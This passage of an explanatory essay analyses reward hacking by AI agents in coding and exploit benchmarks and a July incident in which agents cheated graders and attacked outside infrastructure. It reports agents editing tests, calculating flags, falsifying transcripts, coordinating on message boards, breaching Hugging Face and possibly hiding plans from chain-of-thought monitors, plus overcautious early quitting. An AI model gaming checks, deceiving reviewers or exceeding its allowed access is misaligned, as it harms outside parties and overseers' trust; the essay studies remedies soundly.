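Some of the cheating under the loosest instructions is forgivable, because an agent that has to pass all the tests cannot also follow the specification. But both models still cheated more than 85 percent of the time when the researchers no longer required them to pass all the tests. Stricter instructions helped much less on the more complex SWE-bench tasks, where they lowered GPT-5's cheating rate from 66 to 54 percent and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55 to 50 percent.

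These are 2025 models, and current ones may behave quite differently. The agents could also read the tests that scored them, so they had little reason to be wrong about the grader. ImpossibleBench therefore measures successful reward hacking. It is relevant to false beliefs because it isolates one cause of the July episode, a task with no honest way to pass.

### A way to report a broken task

In the main SWE-bench experiment, Zhong and colleagues told agents to stop if a test was faulty but gave them no way to stop. Agents had to complete a fixed number of turns and kept getting reports of failed tests. The researchers then let agents submit a set phrase that asked for human help and ended the run at once. This produced the large falls in the table's last row, though the effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. Scores on the original tasks fell slightly, presumably because agents sometimes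 gave up on tasks they could have solved.

An agent that cared only about its score would be harder to persuade. In the earlier worked example, an agent that was 90 percent sure of a judge put its chance of passing at 0.50 if it concealed its cheating. It would report a broken task only if the report earned more than half the credit for a pass. If it thought the judge would catch nine in ten concealed cheats, its chance of passing would be

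1 − 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.14

with concealment and 0.145 without, so a credit of 0.15 would be enough. But if it knew that there was no judge, it could cheat and pass for certain, and no partial credit would make it stop.

GPT-5 rarely cheated once it had the option to stop, even though it could see that cheating would pass the tests and Zhong and colleagues mention no credit for stopping. It may have been following its instructions. Or it may have guessed that the researchers were testing whether it would stop, in which case a belief about the grader led it to behave well.

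An option to stop would probably have helped in July. PHASEONE10841 worked out that its task was impossible before it asked other agents for ideas, and with that option it might have reported the fault instead of starting the main message board. The option would not have prevented all contact between agents, since a smaller board that METR found was already about five hours old. OpenAI had also trained the research model to persist, and nobody has published a test of whether such a model would stop if given the option.

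An evaluation meant to find the limit of a model's abilities can underestimate them if the model stops early. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 often judged its target impossible to exploit and gave up. It succeeded on 7 tasks, while the older Opus 4.6 succeeded on 15. An evaluator should therefore count reports of broken tasks separately from failures, and have people or a stronger model check some of those reports.

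In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, OpenAI says it is expanding its use of graders that reward models for correctly identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely. The developers of such a grader have to know which tasks are broken, or it will also reward models for giving up on hard ones. Zhong and colleagues know because they broke the tasks themselves, but ExploitGym's developers have only an estimate.

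### Removing or labelling impossible tasks

Removing the impossible tasks would take away much of the motive for cheating, since nearly all the tasks discussed on the July message board were ones that no model had solved. But impossible tasks are hard to identify, because a working attack proves that a task is possible, while failing to find one doesn't prove that it is impossible. Wang and colleagues don't have a working attack for every task, which they list as a limitation, but they note that this also leaves few complete solutions for models to have seen in training.

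An evaluator could keep only the tasks that somebody has solved, but it would lose the hardest ones, which show how far a new model has advanced. Wang and colleagues' agents succeeded on 239 of the 898 tasks across all their experiments. OpenAI later counted 198 unsolved tasks, so some model had given a correct answer on the other 700. Removing every task left unsolved in the first experiments could therefore have discarded up to 461 tasks that models later answered. The real loss would be smaller, because OpenAI counts any correct flag and some of those answers probably came through a different weakness.

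It is easier to tell every agent, truthfully, that some tasks may be impossible and that reporting this is an acceptable result. Warning agents that a task may be impossible without telling them they can stop and report it could make things worse. One July agent cited the impossibility of its task as a reason to keep attacking outside systems.

A few impossible tasks are worth keeping if the evaluator knows which ones they are. As in ImpossibleBench, an agent can pass these tasks only by cheating, so any pass is evidence of cheating, whatever the agent believed and however well it disguised its work. The tasks would still give agents a motive to cheat, so they belong in an environment where cheating can't harm anyone outside it.

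### Running the announced check

OpenAI could also have made the agents' belief true by running the judge. The judge did well in the ExploitGym paper's own tests, but Wang and colleagues do not describe any tampering in those runs. Other AI readers have done worse. Zhong and colleagues' monitors caught 86 to 89 percent of cheats on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42 to 65 percent on SWE-bench. One monitor accepted an agent's claim that its code preserved compatibility with older software, although the code contradicted the specification.

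The cost looks manageable. METR's AI searches of the July transcripts each cost roughly $25 per transcript, while a two-hour GPT-5.5 run in the ExploitGym paper cost about $35 on average. A judge also has to read only the runs that produced a correct flag.

A good judge would have kept calculated flags out of the score, but it would not have given agents with impossible tasks an honest way to pass. Those agents would have had the same reason to falsify their transcripts, and a forgery that got past the judge would have counted as successful reward hacking. Running the judge therefore protects the score much better than it protects outsiders. It works best together with an option to stop, because agents need less credit for stopping when the judge is effective.

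### Stating the rule truthfully

Instructions can be honest without inviting cheating if they state what the evaluator wants separately from what the automatic grader checks. For ExploitGym, they might read: "Use only the specified weakness. The automatic grader compares flags. We will also review a sample of passing runs and publish an estimate of how many used another route." All of this would be true if OpenAI carried out the review.

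Some agents would still cheat, but they would have less reason to hide it, because the review would not change their automatic score. An agent that suspected its real score came from the review would still have reason to deceive the reviewer. Models also sometimes distrust the information about graders in their prompts, as GPT-5.5 did in Højmark and colleagues' experiment.

The evaluator can get a usable result even if the agents cheat. For example, if a model passes 600 tasks and the evaluator reads 100 of those runs at random and finds 40 unearned, then about 240 of the 600 passes are probably unearned, with a plausible range of roughly 190 to 290. The model's genuine score is then around 360. This score estimate doesn't depend on what the agents believe, but it will be too high if they can fool the reviewers.

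A truthful rule with a sampled review would have been a better choice in July than the bluff. Some agents would still have taken the simple cheat, but the review would have shown how many. If the agents had believed the instructions, they would have had little reason to attack anyone for information about the grader.

### What to publish and what to keep secret

Readers of a benchmark score need to know how the evaluator produced it. In Wang and colleagues' results, GLM-5.1 captured more flags than Claude Opus 4.7 (11 to 9), but Opus 4.7 had more successes (7 to 4), so their ranking depends on whether a judge reviews the runs. A company that leaves out the judge should say so when it publishes its results.

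Such a notice would do little for the agents in the test, because they may have no permitted way to look it up and a company will often publish it after the runs have finished. A later model might learn the notice in training and wrongly assume that the old configuration still applies. An agent can reliably learn the current rule only from the instructions for its current run.

Agents also use published rules to form theories about how they are graded, as they did with the ExploitGym paper in July. An evaluator might therefore prefer to keep the scoring secret. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from agents, successful cheating fell almost to zero, but scores on the solvable tasks fell too. Giving agents read-only access to the tests restored those scores and still prevented the most direct cheat, which was editing the tests.

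The near-zero rate counts only cheats that worked. Zhong and colleagues note that most of the few agents that passed without seeing the tests seemed to have broadened their solutions to allow for unexpected tests. Other agents may have done the same but guessed wrong. That would be a mild version of a mistaken belief about the grader, but a pass rate can't show whether it happened.

Secrecy also gives agents more to gain from stealing details of the grader, which nearly all the attackers in METR's sample already wanted.

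An evaluator can publish the scoring rule and still keep answers and keys secret. According to METR, the calculated flags matched the real one when an agent used the benchmark's default secret value. If OpenAI had replaced this value with one that the agents could not discover, the agents' calculation would have failed even with the whole scoring rule public. Cryptographers follow the same principle when they publish an encryption method and protect only the key. Replacing the value would have removed the easiest cheat in ExploitGym, and OpenAI could then have told the agents the truth with much less risk to the score. Agents could still have captured flags through other weaknesses, as many did in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

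### OpenAI's system-prompt result

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often agents compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. OpenAI reports that this rate "can drop over 100x" when a model runs with ChatGPT's system prompt and harness. A system prompt is a standing set of instructions from the developer, and a harness is the software that connects the model to its tools. OpenAI also reports that the rate can fall below one percent of the baseline with Codex, its coding agent, but describes those experiments as preliminary. The baseline in those experiments used the lighter, more generic prompts that OpenAI uses to evaluate research models.

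This is a very large effect, but it doesn't show that the agents' beliefs about the grader changed. OpenAI measured attacks on infrastructure and did not report what the agents expected a grader to check. Codex's system prompt encourages the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. An agent could follow that advice and still expect a strict judge. In the earlier decision model, the prompt probably raised k, the weight the agent gives to harm, and may have left q, its credence in a check, unchanged.

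An agent could also avoid attacking infrastructure and still submit a calculated flag or plant a false log in its own container, and OpenAI's description doesn't cover either behaviour. OpenAI changed the prompt and the harness together, so it is unclear which mattered. It also doesn't name the model it tested.

A hundredfold reduction may not be enough at the scale of the July runs. If 5 percent of 20,000 agents would otherwise attack infrastructure, about 10 still would after the reduction. In July, one agent's discovery spread to hundreds of others within hours.

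A prompt about staying in bounds should not stop an agent from attacking its assigned target, but a cautious model might read it too broadly and hold back. OpenAI does not report ExploitGym scores with and without the production prompt, so the effect on the evaluation is unknown.

### When the agent is wrong anyway

An agent may still get the grader wrong even when the evaluator states the rule truthfully and runs the judge. It may think the instructions are a trap, or believe that the judge will fail any run in which the flag appears too early. Better information can't help here, because the agent has already rejected or misunderstood what it was told. An option to stop may still work if the agent trusts it. Tasks known to be impossible and a review of sampled runs can still help the evaluator correct the score.

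Preventing harm then depends on containment, monitoring and the agent's own unwillingness to cause it. OpenAI says the monitor it now uses to read chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI is judging this in hindsight, and the July agents wrote about their plans openly. An agent that knows about such a monitor has a real reason to hide its plans, so the monitor may work less well on later models.

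Training is the most ambitious remedy, because it is meant to make a model follow the intent of its task whatever it believes about the grader. OpenAI plans to penalise unsafe behaviour throughout reinforcement learning, train models more on harm to third parties, and set thresholds for intervening in a training run. It has not yet published results. It also admits that the line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour is hard to draw, because people often want an agent to find shortcuts.

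OpenAI's plan to use more graders that assess how a model did its task carries a further risk. A model trained this way learns, correctly, that graders often check its methods. It may then expect a check in evaluations that have none, as the July agents did. That expectation would be harmless in a model that had really learned to follow the intent of its tasks, because it would report an impossible task whether or not it expected a check.
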